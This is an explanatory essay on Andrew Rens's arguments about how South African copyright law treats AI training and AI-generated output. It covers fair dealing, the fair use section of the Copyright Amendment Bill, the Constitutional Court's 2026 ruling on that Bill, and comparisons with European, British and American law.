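# Andrew Rens on copyright, text and data mining, and AI training in African law

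## What AI training copies, and why Rens finds South African law unclear

Andrew Rens is a South African lawyer who studies how copyright law should treat artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that African countries should clearly permit most uses of protected works to train AI models and grant no copyright in what the models produce. He studied arts and law at the University of the Witwatersrand, worked as a public interest lawyer at its law clinic and earned a doctorate at Duke University in the United States for research on copyright and educational materials. *Right to Research in Africa, South Africa 2023* (2023), a collection of conference biographies, lists him as founding legal lead of Creative Commons South Africa, part of an international movement whose standard licences let authors share their work on stated terms. By early 2020 he was a senior research fellow at Research ICT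 Africa, a Cape Town think tank (*Ria welcomes Dr Andrew Rens as senior research fellow*, 2020). The think tank now describes him as a researcher there, an independent consultant on technology regulation and a practising attorney.

The dispute Rens writes about arises from how developers build AI models. Machine learning, the dominant method, trains a network of adjustable numbers to do a task, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence, without anyone writing out the rules. Developers run a large collection of examples, called the training corpus, through the network repeatedly until it performs the task well enough. Some corpora consist of facts that nobody owns, such as weather readings, but others contain text, photographs, video or software, which usually have owners and which a computer cannot process without copying.

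### Copyright and its exceptions

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right, for a limited time, to do certain things with it or authorise others to do them. It does not have to be registered. It protects the way an author expresses an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself. The South African rules are in the *Copyright Act 98 of 1978* (1978), whose updated text is on SAFLII, a public legal database. Under sections 6 and 7, the owner of a text, a piece of music or an artistic work controls its reproduction "in any manner or form" and its adaptation. Every photograph counts as an artistic work, whatever its quality, and copyright in a published photograph runs for 50 years after the year of publication, so most photographs on the web are still in copyright. Copying a substantial part of a work is enough to infringe. Mikioni (2024) explains in *Examining Copyright Infringement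 and Liability in Generative Artificial Intelligence Training and Use*, a University of Cape Town dissertation, that South African courts judge what is substantial more by quality than by quantity.

A copyright exception lets people use a work without the owner's permission. Fair dealing, the South African model, covers only a closed list of purposes, so a user with any other purpose has no defence, however harmless the use. Under fair use, the United States model, any purpose may qualify, and a court weighs several factors to decide whether the particular use was fair. Section 12A of South Africa's pending Copyright Amendment Bill would introduce fair use. Some legislatures have also written a specific exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of text, images or other data to find patterns. South Africa's 1978 Copyright Act contains no such exception.

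South African law has a short list of fair dealing purposes. Section 12(1) allows fair dealing with a literary or musical work for a person's own research, study or private use, for criticism or review, and for reporting current events in a newspaper, magazine, broadcast or film. Later sections also allow fair dealing with photographs, other artistic works and broadcasts for research. For films, sound recordings and computer programs, fair dealing is limited to criticism or review and news reporting, so it does not cover copying them for research.

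To qualify for the defence, a dealing must be fair as well as serve a listed purpose, and the Act does not define fairness. According to Miggels (2025), in *The Implementation of the Fair Use Exception into South African Copyright Law*, only one court case has tested section 12(1), *Moneyweb v Media24*, a 2016 High Court dispute between two news publishers over copied articles. The judge called fairness "an elastic concept" that depends on the facts of each case, and drew on the factors in American fair use law to apply it. Miggels concludes that fair dealing never really provided the certainty its defenders value.

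### From a thousand photographs to a model

In 2023 Rens and his colleague Hanani Hlomani explained AI training to members of the Western Cape Provincial Parliament. Their slides list the steps in the process, with a copyright question for each. Suppose a small team wants to train a program to recognise disease in maize, and collects 1,000 photographs of maize leaves from the web to do so.

| Step | What the team does | Question Rens and Hlomani attach |
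|---|---|---|
| Compiling the corpus | Downloads the 1,000 photographs | Reproduction, or a temporary copy? |
| Technical pre-processing | Crops and resizes them to one format | Reproduction |
| Annotation | Labels each leaf healthy or diseased | Adaptation or derivative work? |
| Redaction | Deletes copies from the corpus | Deletion of a reproduction |
| Training | Runs the corpus through the network | A new software work? |
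| Static model | Keeps the finished recogniser | A new software work? |

Downloading is the clearest case of copying. The team now holds new copies of 1,000 whole photographs, and the Act reserves reproduction in any form to the owner. Deleting the copies afterwards does not undo the copying. Calling them temporary would not obviously help either, because the fair dealing sections and those near them make special allowance for short-lived copies only where a broadcaster makes them for its own broadcasts and destroys them within six months.

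Pre-processing and annotation are harder to classify. The Act's definition of adaptation, for an artistic work, includes a transformation that leaves its "original or substantial features" recognisable. Mikioni argues that this covers shrinking an image to save memory and adding visual noise to it, a technique used in training image generators. The argument about shrinking is persuasive, but the one about noise weakens as more noise is added, because those features must remain recognisable. Keeping a label such as "diseased" in a separate file does not change the photograph, so it hardly seems to be an adaptation. The classification makes little difference to the team, because the owner controls both reproduction and adaptation.

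When Rens and Hlomani reach the training step, they stop asking whether the team has infringed existing rights and ask whether it has made something new. This leaves out a possible infringement, since legal scholars cited by Mikioni point out that a computer may copy the same data many times during training. The finished recogniser may have its own copyright even if the team broke the law in building it, as section 2(3) of the 1978 Act does not disqualify a work merely because making it infringed copyright in another work.

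Rens and Hlomani draw three questions from these steps. The first is whether training infringes copyright in the individual works in the corpus. They answer "Maybe", but say the law should clearly permit most training. The second is whether a model's outputs infringe copyright in those works. They answer "Very very rarely", and say existing law can deal with the cases that arise. The third is whether the outputs themselves have copyright. They think probably not, but want Parliament to remove any doubt.

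The answer about infringing outputs is easy to accept for the maize recogniser, which produces only a word or two, but it needs more support for systems that generate pictures or prose. The slides give no figures for how often such systems reproduce their training material, and the longer written submission that went with them mentions an American lawsuit, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which artists allege that this happens.

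### The argument from uncertainty

Rens, Msipa and Hlomani told the provincial parliament in *Written submissions on aspects of the Copyright Amendment Bill [B13B-2017]* that the 1978 Act leaves unclear whether AI training infringes copyright. They stress that training differs from ordinary copying because a system uses the works, not a human reader or viewer, and the purpose is neither entertainment nor education. No South African court has settled the matter. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a guide for practitioners by Pekar, du Plessis and colleagues (2026), reports no landmark copyright cases on AI in the country.

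Rens has made much the same argument against requiring permission from copyright owners since at least 2020, when he drafted Research ICT Africa's *Comment on Draft Impact of Artificial Intelligence on IP Policy* for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. He wrote that the requirement would multiply the cost of assembling datasets and largely preclude this kind of AI development in developing countries. He took the argument to South Africa's Parliament in August 2021. According to Research ICT Africa's *RIA champions innovation friendly changes to copyright*, tracing every owner in a training set of thousands or hundreds of thousands of photographs is impossible. In the 2023 submission, Rens and colleagues call it impossible in practice even for 1,000 images.

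The ownership rules of the 1978 Act partly support Rens. The photographer normally owns a photograph, but an employer generally owns one that an employee takes on the job, and a client who commissions and pays for one owns that too. The person credited under a picture of a maize leaf may therefore be the wrong person to ask. Still, a thousand enquiries might take a tedious and expensive year, but they do not sound impossible. The team could also look for photographs under open licences, whose owners have given permission in advance. Rens helped to bring such licences to South Africa, yet the submission does not discuss them. His argument is much stronger for a corpus of millions of scattered items, and weaker where one publisher or archive owns many works and can license them together.

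Rens and colleagues also argue that when the law is unclear, researchers and entrepreneurs with little money tend to avoid the risk of a lawsuit while richer technology companies accept it, so the uncertainty in effect bans the poor. Rens, Hlomani and Msipa (2023), in *Clarifying copyright to enable AI research in Africa*, add that Africa is already missing from both the data and the outputs of models from the Global North, so the continent needs its own capacity. According to the slides, big technology companies "don't need a copyright exception", because their terms and conditions already let them use millions of South Africans' images and texts.

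The submission cites no survey or case to support the claim about risk, but an American settlement illustrates one side of it. Authors sued the AI company Anthropic for copying their books to train its model Claude. According to ENS's *AI, IP And Class Actions* (2025), the court held that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use but that building a permanent library from pirate sites was not, and Anthropic settled for 1.5 billion dollars, or roughly 3,000 dollars a book. Few companies could risk a settlement that large, and a university laboratory in Cape Town could not. The case also weakens the remark about terms and conditions, which fits companies that run social networks or photo services but not Anthropic, which had to find its books elsewhere.

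Where a company trains its models may matter more than its willingness to take legal risks. The exclusive rights in the 1978 Act cover acts done "in the Republic", and a company that copies and trains in the United States does neither in South Africa. ENS, a large African law firm, tells AI developers that training where the law offers a defence is a distinct advantage. A local team without foreign offices or servers can't choose to train elsewhere, which makes Rens's claim of unequal burdens stronger than he presents it.

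A commentator in the Mail & Guardian's *AI muddies the copyright issue* (2025) argued, however, that the giants would gain from the Bill because its most troubling provisions would help them train their systems on copyright works. Legal uncertainty also hurts artists. Research ICT Africa's *Intellectual property policy for Just AI in Africa*, which summarises a 2025 paper by Rens, lists the lack of clear precedent as one reason it is difficult for artists to sue AI companies.

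### Is the law really unclear?

Several lawyers find the 1978 Act much less ambiguous than Rens does. ENS argues that feeding unlicensed books into a commercial language model on a large scale "would almost certainly constitute infringement", whether or not the copies were pirated, because it fits none of the fair dealing purposes. Mikioni reaches a similar conclusion. The Appellate Division held in *Galago Publishers v Erasmus* that to reproduce means to copy, and trainers copy whole works, so Mikioni considers training without permission an infringement on its face and says that relying on fair dealing to excuse it would be "a bold move". In a comment on the 2017 version of the Bill, published by the website infojustice, even academics who wanted a more permissive law called machine learning and text mining "arguably unlawful" in South Africa, since both rely on copying as an intermediate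 technical step.

These lawyers have the stronger argument on whether copying takes place. A downloaded photograph is a copy even if the purpose is new, as Rens and his colleagues emphasise. The main doubt is whether the fair dealing defence covers training as research. Mikioni rejects the defence because companies such as OpenAI profit from their models, so their copying is neither private study nor personal use. But section 12(1) also lists research, and its wording does not exclude commercial research. Miggels, who calls the position still unclear, allows that training might qualify if the developer builds the system for research. A university team studying maize disease would have a reasonable argument that its copying qualifies. It would then have to persuade a judge that copying 1,000 entire photographs was fair, with only one High Court decision, about news articles, as guidance.

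Rens's "maybe" therefore fits research on text and photographs much better than it fits other training. It does not fit a speech recogniser trained on sound recordings or a coding assistant trained on software, because fair dealing for research does not cover those works. It fits a commercial chatbot only if a court were willing to read "research" very broadly. If South Africa wants such systems built at home, it needs an exception more urgently than Rens claims. Where the Act already forbids the copying, he is also asking for more than clarification, because a new exception would take away the right that authors and publishers now have to refuse the copying or charge for it.

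## Fair use in the Copyright Amendment Bill and the Constitutional Court's ruling of 2026

Section 12A of the Copyright Amendment Bill contains the exception that Rens wants. It would let a court excuse any kind of copying it finds fair. South Africa's Parliament has passed the Bill twice, but it is still not law.

The government published a draft of the Bill for comment in July 2015 and introduced the Bill in the National Assembly on 16 May 2017, according to the Constitutional Court's judgment in *Ex parte President of the Republic of South Africa* (2026). In 2018 the Assembly's trade committee looked for a middle way between fair dealing and fair use. SAnews' *Trade, Industry Committee adopts copyright bills* (2018) describes the result as a hybrid, similar to Singapore's law, with general principles of fairness, examples of fair purposes, and separate exceptions for education, libraries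 and people with disabilities. The Assembly adopted the Bill on 5 December 2018 and the upper house followed on 28 March 2019, according to a presentation by the trade department (dtic, 2022).

President Cyril Ramaphosa sent the Bill back to Parliament unsigned in June 2020 because he had doubts about the procedure and about whether several sections were constitutional. The trade committee asked for comments a year later. In *Written submissions on aspects of the Copyright Amendment Bill*, Rens (2021) defended section 12A of version B13B and urged the committee to pass the Bill without delay. Parliament amended the Bill further and sent version B13F to the President in February 2024. By then he was satisfied with the procedure but still had doubts about the substance, and on 10 October 2024 he asked the Constitutional Court to decide whether it was constitutional.

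### How section 12A works

The section starts with a list of purposes: research, private study and personal use; criticism and review; reporting current events; scholarship, teaching and education; comment, parody, satire and similar forms; preserving library, archive and museum collections and giving access to them; and the proper performance of public administration. The words "such as" introduce the list, which makes these purposes examples, and a user with another purpose could still try to show that the use was fair. AI training is not on the list, though a university team could often describe its training as research.

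Even when a use has a listed purpose, the court must consider every relevant factor to decide whether it is fair, including four that the section names. In the version that the Parliament of South Africa (2021) advertised for public comment, these are the nature of the work, the amount taken in relation to the whole, the purpose and character of the use, and the use's "substitution effect" on the potential market for the work. The later version kept this wording in substance. Under purpose and character, a court asks whether the use serves a different purpose from the original, and whether it is commercial or for non-profit research, library or educational ends.

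Rens wrote that, under this test, training an algorithm to recognise a cow would probably be fair, while training a system to produce competing works that harm the market for the originals probably would not. On that reasoning, a developer who downloads 10,000 photographs of cattle to build a recogniser for farmers has a stronger case than one who downloads them to sell generated pictures to magazines. Rens bases the distinction on the market, but a court would weigh all four factors.

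| Factor | Cow recogniser | Picture generator |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the work | Photographs, some creative and some plain records | The same |
| Amount taken | Whole photographs, which counts against the developer | The same |
| Purpose and character | Different from that of a photograph; stronger if non-profit | Output does the same job as a photograph, for sale |
| Substitution effect | Almost none, as a recogniser cannot illustrate an article | Magazines may buy generated pictures instead |

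The argument for fair use is stronger for the recogniser because it serves a different purpose from the photographs and doesn't compete with them for customers. This distinction is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that can both name the animal in a photograph and generate a new picture of one. Rens wrote before such systems became common. A court would have to decide whether one competing use makes all the copying unfair.

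The test also refers to the market for "the work in question". A generator seldom replaces one particular photograph, because a magazine that needs a picture of a cow could use any of thousands. Yet generated pictures could take much of the trade from cattle photographers as a group. Rens's phrase about competing works suggests that he would count this harm, but the words "the work in question" leave a developer room to argue otherwise.

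Lost licence fees are another problem. American courts consider the effect of a use on a work's value as well as on its potential market. Rens (2019), in *Comments on the Copyright Amendment Bill before the National Council of Provinces*, described the South African factor in the same terms, but section 12A mentions only substitution. A photographer who might have sold a licence to the recogniser's developer loses money even though nobody uses the recogniser in place of a photograph. An American expert gave evidence to the Constitutional Court that this difference would make the exception wider than its American model, according to Myburgh in *Amendment of the amendment of the Copyright Amendment Bill?*, an interview with a retired copyright attorney who opposes the Bill.

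In another respect, section 12A is stricter than American law. Myburgh points out that users must name the source and the author if the work shows them. Developers would therefore need to keep the credits when they collect the photographs, and perhaps publish them with the dataset.

Section 12C would allow temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process and have no independent economic significance. Rens gives the example of web pages, which networks and browsers copy repeatedly before anyone can read them. The section might also cover copies that exist only while a model is being trained, if the training is itself a lawful use, but it would not cover a stored corpus.

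### The argument for an open list

Rens prefers fair use mainly because a legislature cannot list uses nobody has yet invented. Rens told the upper house in 2019 that narrow exceptions deal with problems lawmakers already know about but do nothing for new ones. An open rule lets courts work out which new uses drive innovation and which are illegitimate.

His best example is *Google v Oracle*, which the United States Supreme Court decided on 5 April 2021. Programs work together through application programming interfaces, or APIs, and connecting two programs often requires some of the same code in both. Google had copied such code from Oracle's Java software for its Android phones, and the Court held that the copying was fair use. Congress had passed the fair use provision in 1976, long before smartphones existed. Rens argued that section 12A would assure South African developers of the same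 freedom. The Bill also has a specific exception for making programs work together, section 19B, but he doubted that its detailed conditions allowed everything an API needs. Section 19B supports his argument well, because the drafters had foreseen the problem and may still have written the exception too narrowly.

He made a similar comparison for AI. The European Union had written a separate exception for text and data mining, which Rens, citing one legal scholar, said was regarded as unworkable. In the United States, he found "widespread agreement" that fair use covers most machine learning, citing a 2020 report by the patent office. That agreement has not lasted, and American authors and artists have since sued AI companies over this question.

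*Google v Oracle* also shows how long it can take to find out what an open rule allows. Oracle sued in 2010, and two of the world's richest software companies waited more than ten years for an answer. A small team building software to recognise cattle, the kind of developer Rens wants to free from legal doubt, would benefit from section 12A only once its lawyers could predict how a judge would rule. In 2023 Rens and his colleagues asked Parliament to reduce this doubt by mentioning "informational analysis" in the Bill.

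### The President's objections and Rens's replies

Section 25 of the Constitution forbids arbitrary deprivation of property, and the President wrote in his 2020 letter that the new exceptions might do this. Rens answered that no court had definitively decided whether copyright is property in this sense. He cited a 2019 patent case, which he read as treating patents as an "artificial monopoly" rather than property. Even if copyright is property, he argued, a law deprives the owner only if it interferes with that property specifically and substantially, and limiting the owner's control in some instances is not enough. He added that a deprivation would not be arbitrary if it had an important purpose and careful limits. He thought section 12A had both, because flexibility is itself an important purpose when technology changes quickly and the substitution factor protects the owner's market.

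The letter also raised two World Intellectual Property Organization treaties, one on copyright and one on performances and sound recordings, which South Africa had signed but not joined. Rens replied that they were therefore not binding, and that breaching a treaty is not necessarily a constitutional problem. This reply gives his position only limited support, because the dispute was really about the three-step test, which also appears in the main international copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, to which South Africa belongs. Under the test, an exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

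Rens therefore argued that section 12A also passes the test. The United States belongs to the same treaties, and no other member has challenged its fair use provision. Rens had earlier named eight other places with similar laws, including Uganda, Israel, South Korea and the Philippines, and reported no challenge to any of them at the World Trade Organization. This lack of challenges is weak evidence that fair use is lawful, because governments have many reasons for not starting trade disputes. It is better evidence that South Africa would run little risk by adopting fair use, although section 12A differs from the American provision by including, for instance, a public administration purpose.

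The President had also suggested that section 12A might violate the freedom of trade, occupation and profession. Rens quoted this objection but did not answer it separately.

In the Constitutional Court, the President and some of the outside parties argued that section 12A was vague and too broad, according to the law firm Spoor & Fisher. Academic critics had long said that fair use would create legal uncertainty. Miggels calls this an exaggeration and replies that courts in the United States and Singapore have applied fair use successfully, so South African judges would have decisions to draw on. The critics are right that fair use is less certain than a closed list of permitted purposes in one respect. Judges decide what is fair under both systems, but a closed list tells a photographer which purposes can never qualify.

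### The judgment of 26 June 2026

The Constitutional Court upheld section 12A. Justice Mhlantla wrote the main judgment, which seven other judges joined. Nobody had yet used the new exceptions, so the Court asked whether their reasonably foreseeable consequences would make them unconstitutional. According to the Court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), the judges held that section 12A's fair use standard is not vague and that the deprivation it imposes on owners is limited and justified.

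The factors were central to this conclusion because the judges thought these factors constrained the exception sufficiently. They noted that several other countries had adopted fair use without a successful international challenge. Spoor & Fisher report that the Court did not consider a shortage of decisions a reason to reject fair use, since South Africa has little case law on fair dealing either. It expected judges to develop the rules in time. *Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* reports that the judges preferred an open rule to a closed list because an open rule can adapt to creative and cultural developments, and that they warned that overregulated copyright can stifle innovation.

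The majority found part of the Bill unconstitutional. Section 12D(1) to (5) would have given educational institutions broad powers to copy works, including whole textbooks in some circumstances. The majority held that these subsections went further than the right to education required, and that the state, rather than authors, should bear the cost of learning materials. The subsections also failed the three-step test.

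Justice Majiedt disagreed on this point alone. He thought the majority had given too much weight to property and too little to education, equality and the interests of children. He would instead have applied the article of the Berne Convention that deals specifically with teaching. According to the Constitutional Court's summary of his judgment, he also objected that the majority had weighed the competing interests without evidence of how the subsections would work in practice.

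The Court did not rule on sections 6A, 7A and 8A, which would give authors and performers a share of royalties even after they had transferred their copyright. The President objected to these sections on a ground that he had never raised with Parliament, and the Constitution requires him to raise it there first. The Court also declined to consider complaints about provisions outside his referral, including a time limit on transfers of copyright and a rule overriding contracts. It upheld section 12A only "within the scope of the President's referral", so copyright owners can challenge that section again once it is in force.

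### How Rens's arguments fared

Rens made his arguments to Parliament. Others defended the Bill in court, including Currie, Webber and colleagues (2025), who argued on behalf of the group ReCreate in *Copyright Reforms are Constitutional*. Where the judges agreed with Rens, they may have done so without reading his work.

The Court agreed with Rens on the provisions he cared about most, upholding sections 12A, 12C and 19B, which he had called the innovation exceptions. It shared his view that the factors in section 12A keep it from being arbitrary, and it gave some weight to the lack of successful challenges abroad.

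The Court rejected Rens's suggestion that copyright might not be constitutional property. Myburgh says the Court recognised it as property unequivocally and for the first time, and the judges treated section 12A as a deprivation that needed a justification. Whatever happens to the Bill, any exception Parliament writes for AI will have to meet the same standard. The Court also considered treaty obligations as part of the property question, although Rens had doubted that they belonged in the referral. It also disagreed with him about section 12D, which he had urged Parliament to leave unchanged but had not defended in detail.

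The judges did not decide whether AI training is fair use. Adams & Adams, a law firm that acted for one of the outside parties, says in *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling* that neither the Bill nor the judgment addresses generative AI. The firm argues that the judgment nevertheless rules out using section 12A for mass commercial copying to train systems whose output competes with the copied works. It says the Court made the substitution effect a mandatory constraint and held that the words "such as" do not open the section's list to every possible use.

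Rens had drawn almost the same line in 2021, when he said that training a model to produce competing works would probably be unfair. The firm's argument does not rule out training a model that recognises cows, so he and the firm disagree less about his own examples than about the models between them. For those models, the judges' reported remarks about adaptability and innovation help AI developers. Their reported account of transformative use helps them less, because it describes a creator taking a limited part of a work to make a new one, such as a parody, while developers copy whole works.

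Myburgh adds that the Court never mentioned in its analysis whether a use serves a different purpose from the original. A difference in purpose is probably the most useful consideration for a developer, who can argue that nobody will look at or read the copies. Copyright owners could rely on the ruling on textbooks, in which the majority objected to copying that would damage an established market. A publisher that sells licences for AI training could argue that free copying damages its market too.

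### The Bill after the judgment

The President cannot sign the Bill while it contains unconstitutional provisions, so it has to go back to Parliament. The trade committee will then consider it for the fourth time, by Myburgh's count. Parliament could replace the five subsections, delete them or reject the Bill, or the government could withdraw it. Adams & Adams want Parliament to use the delay to commission an independent study of the Bill's economic effects and to deal with generative AI.

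Blind SA, which represents blind and visually impaired people, wants the trade minister, Parks Tau, to reintroduce the Bill without the five subsections and otherwise unchanged. In *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries*, Broughton (2026) reported on 20 October 2026 that the organisation was still waiting for Tau to decide what to put before the National Assembly and when. The Southern African Music Rights Organisation (SAMRO, 2026) told its members and music users that the judgment did not change the copyright rules now in force. The 1978 Act still applies, and a team that downloads photographs of cattle today can rely only on fair dealing.

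## The 2023 proposal to name AI research in the Bill and protect human artists

In their 2023 submission to the Western Cape Provincial Parliament, Rens, Samantha Msipa and Hanani Hlomani proposed adding "including informational analysis" after "research" in section 12A's list of purposes. They used "informational analysis" to cover text mining, data mining and AI training. The item would then have begun "Research, including informational analysis, private study or personal use". They also sent a similar submission to the trade committee of the National Council of Provinces, the upper house of the national Parliament.

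### Three words in section 12A

They thought the addition was unnecessary because section 12A of the Bill already permitted AI training wherever a court found it fair. They still wanted the Bill to name AI training, to encourage researchers who might otherwise fear a lawsuit. They pointed out that the need for such a provision was unknown when the government introduced the Bill in 2017.

The amendment would have removed only a small part of the uncertainty that, in the authors' view, deters people who cannot afford lawyers. A developer would no longer have had to persuade a judge that training counts as research, but would still have had to show that the particular copying was fair under the four factors, which is harder. The amendment was also loosely drafted, since it did not define informational analysis and a reader could take the new phrase to mean that private study and personal use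 are kinds of research.

However, the words would have been useful after the Constitutional Court's ruling of June 2026. Adams & Adams now argue that mass copying for commercial AI systems does not share the attributes of the research and educational purposes listed in section 12A. The firm could hardly make this argument if Parliament had named informational analysis, though its argument about competing outputs would stand.

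Parliament did not adopt the proposal. The National Council of Provinces' *Select Committee Amendments to Copyright Amendment Bill* lists the changes that turned version B13D into B13F. Most insert "equitable remuneration" beside "royalties", and none concerns informational analysis, human authorship or algorithms. Miggels, who cites B13F, quotes section 12A without the three words. Keyan Tomaselli, a humanities professor at the University of Johannesburg, gives a likely reason in the Mail & Guardian's *Copyright Bill feeds into Big Tech's agenda to grab creative content* (2024). He writes that at the 2023 hearings the trade department conceded it had not considered AI when it developed the Bill, and left the subject for later legislation.

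### Narrower exceptions in Europe and Britain

Rens and Hlomani told the provincial parliament that the European Union and Britain had narrow, detailed exceptions that "don't work", and that Britain was already debating how to change its own. Their slides give no example of a failure, and the submission relies on a single 2021 paper by the legal scholar Christophe Geiger.

Under a 2019 European directive, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy and mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Everyone else, including companies, may also mine such works unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. In 2023, British law allowed people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research.

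The European rule may well be better for universities than section 12A, because their researchers know before they start that they may copy, and no judge has to weigh the four fair use factors afterwards. A start-up is worse off under the British and European rules, because the British exception excludes commercial work and in Europe the company must check a large corpus for reservations. Parliament could combine the two approaches, with a fixed rule for research institutions and fair use for everyone else.

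The European rule also gives an illustrator a way to refuse, which section 12A does not. Both European and British law require lawful access, but the wording Rens and his colleagues proposed does not. Section 12A mentions a "lawful copy" only in connection with personal use, so a court would have to decide how much it matters that a developer trained on pirated works.

Israel has a fair use law, and in December 2022 its Ministry of Justice published a legal opinion that fair use generally covers AI training, with some limits. South Africa's government could do the same if section 12A becomes law. An opinion would not bind the courts, but it would give small developers some guidance without a lawsuit.

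### American rulings since the proposal

In 2023 Rens and his colleagues still wrote of "widespread agreement" that American fair use covers most machine learning, though American judges had barely considered the question for generative AI. In June 2025 two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on it within a week of each other.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors over Claude, the judge accepted training on purchased books as fair use but did not accept the pirated library. According to *South Africa* (2025), an article by the South African law firm Bowmans, the judge accepted the training because its purpose was to create something different. The authors had not alleged that Claude's output infringed their copyright, so the judge did not rule on output.

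The authors also argued that training would lead to an explosion of competing works. The judge replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. That comparison ignores scale, because a pupil may grow up to publish a few books, while a model can produce thousands of texts in a day.

Mareka's *Copyright Policy Considerations for Botswana and South Africa* cites the other judge's decision, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, for the view that generative AI could flood the market with endless outputs and that this harm weighs against fair use. Meta still won because the writers who sued had not produced enough evidence of the harm.

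By the time Anthropic agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement, only the piracy claims were still in dispute. The South African novelist Zakes Mda was among the claimants, according to the Mail & Guardian. Under the judge's reasoning, a company that buys one copy of each book owes the author nothing more for training on it.

The 2023 claim about American law has therefore held up fairly well for copies that a developer obtains lawfully, though neither decision binds other American courts. The claim is much less secure where a model's output competes with the works it was trained on.

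### Copyright only for human work

The other half of the proposal concerned AI output. A new section 2A(3) would limit copyright to "the products of a natural person's skill, effort and creativity". In any copyright dispute, the author would have to prove that the work, or the disputed part of it, was a human product. Prompting an automated system and then selecting, filtering or sequencing its output would not be enough. Rens, Msipa and Hlomani also wanted to insert "natural" before "person" in six parts of the 1978 Act's definition of an author.

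Their main reason was that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and AI companies do not need the encouragement. The slides point out that Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and another 10 billion in January 2023. Copyright in millions of outputs would be a windfall for such companies, and Parliament could hardly take it back once they had an interest in keeping it. The authors also feared that courts would gradually extend protection from works with some human authorship to works with almost none. They cited the United States Copyright Office, which in 2022 refused to register an AI-generated picture because it had no human author.

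This fear has some support in patent law. South Africa accepted an AI system called DABUS as an inventor on a patent, while other countries refused, according to Research ICT Africa's summary of Rens's 2025 paper.

The 1978 Act leaves a similar opening because it recognises computer-generated works and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as their author. Inserting "natural" before "person" would prevent a company from being the author, but an individual who arranged for a machine to paint a picture still could be. The definition would then conflict with the new section 2A(3), so Parliament would do better to delete it.

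Hlomani and Rens argued in the Daily Maverick article *Artificial intelligence, copyright infringement and protection* that AI output fails South Africa's originality test in any case, because the test requires effort, skill and creativity. They added that if a person edits the output significantly, copyright covers only that person's contribution.

The rule on proof could hurt the artists it should help. At present, a court must presume that the person named as author on copies of a book or picture is the author unless someone proves otherwise. Under the proposal, an illustrator who sues a company for copying her drawings would have to prove that she made them herself, even if she drew them in 1995. She could use dated sketches to prove this, but might struggle if she had kept only the finished pictures. It would be fairer to require such proof only after the company had produced some evidence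 that she used AI.

The exclusion of selecting and sequencing is stricter than American practice. The US Copyright Office protected the text of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with pictures from the image generator Midjourney, and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Under the South African proposal, the sequence of pictures alone would not be protected. Mareka also cites the scholar Matthew Sag, who expects that extensive and deliberate prompting may one day lead to copyright.

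The exclusion would also affect software developers. A programmer who asks an AI system for code, tests five versions and keeps the best has only prompted, selected and filtered. A South African company that built a product this way would have no copyright in the code, a drawback that Rens and his colleagues do not discuss.

The restriction would also be of doubtful help to artists. In the Daily Maverick article, Hlomani and Rens call it the most pragmatic remedy because it would reduce the incentive to generate replacements for artists' work. Yet they also write that copyright is unlikely to motivate AI developers. The restriction might influence some customers instead. A film studio needs exclusive rights in what it releases, so it would have a reason to keep hiring people. But a shop that wants a picture for a poster may not mind if others copy it, and could reuse other people's AI pictures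 for free.

A separate amendment would have added algorithms to the Bill's list of things that copyright does not protect. Its purpose was to stop companies from using copyright to block action against biased systems, but companies could still have kept their systems secret.

### Training a model to imitate one artist

Rens and his colleagues said that section 12A would not permit training only on a particular artist's works to imitate her style. They took this limit from the Israeli opinion. The submission gives no other example of unfair training, and the sentence that should list examples breaks off after "for example".

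Copyright does not protect style, so a painter may study another artist's pictures and work in the same manner. But a developer has to copy the pictures to train a model on them. Someone who copies all 300 of an illustrator's published drawings and then sells imitations to her clients would find it hard to defend the purpose of the copying or its effect on her market.

Most cases are less clear. A company that trains a model on 100 million pictures, including those 300, has used other work besides hers and can say that it never meant to imitate her. The model may still imitate her when a customer types her name. If fairness depends on the contents of the corpus or the developer's aim, the rule will stop a small imitator but not the largest companies. A court could avoid that result by asking how many commissions she loses, whatever else is in the corpus.

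### Who gains from fair use

Sadulla Karjiker, a professor of intellectual property law at Stellenbosch University, objects in the Mail & Guardian that fair use suits large technology companies because it lets them copy first and leaves authors to find the money to sue. He says authors accept poor settlements because lawsuits are expensive and hard to predict. In his view, the authors in the Anthropic case received their money "in spite of" fair use. He adds that countries with fair dealing have seen less litigation over AI.

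Karjiker is right about the settlement, since the fair use ruling took away the authors' claim over the purchased books. His comparison of lawsuits is weaker, because many of the biggest AI companies are American and authors have good reason to sue them in the United States.

Tomaselli goes further and suspects that the Bill's drafters may have wanted a haven for machine learning. He mentions a workshop that Google co-hosted with the trade department before 2017, and reports in the Mail & Guardian that American lawyers for AI developers had asked when the Bill would become law. He does not name the lawyers or their clients. The workshop took place years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of a plan to train such systems.

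Rens and Hlomani reply that large technology companies already have the permission they need under their terms of service. Mareka gives two supporting examples. Meta trained its image generator Emu on public posts from its own platforms, and X trained its chatbot Grok on posts from X. But terms of service bind only the people who accept them. If a visitor to a gallery photographs a painting and posts it, the painter has not agreed to those terms. Local developers need the exception more than Meta does, but it would also let Meta copy books and newspapers that nobody has posted.

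### Paying artists

Rens argues that nobody can trace every owner. This argument is much weaker against requiring payment than against requiring permission, because a developer can pay into a fund without asking anyone. Mareka, a lawyer in Botswana, would let non-commercial researchers train models without paying, but would have artists compensated when commercial developers use their work.

Mareka considers a licensing platform where artists offer their works for training in return for a fee. This would spare developers thousands of separate negotiations, but it would not address copying that has already taken place. The legal scholars Pasquale and Sun propose instead that AI developers pay copyright owners a share of their yearly revenue. Owners could also have a work removed from the training data once they found an output that might infringe their rights. Mareka would vary the levy with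 a company's turnover to protect small developers.

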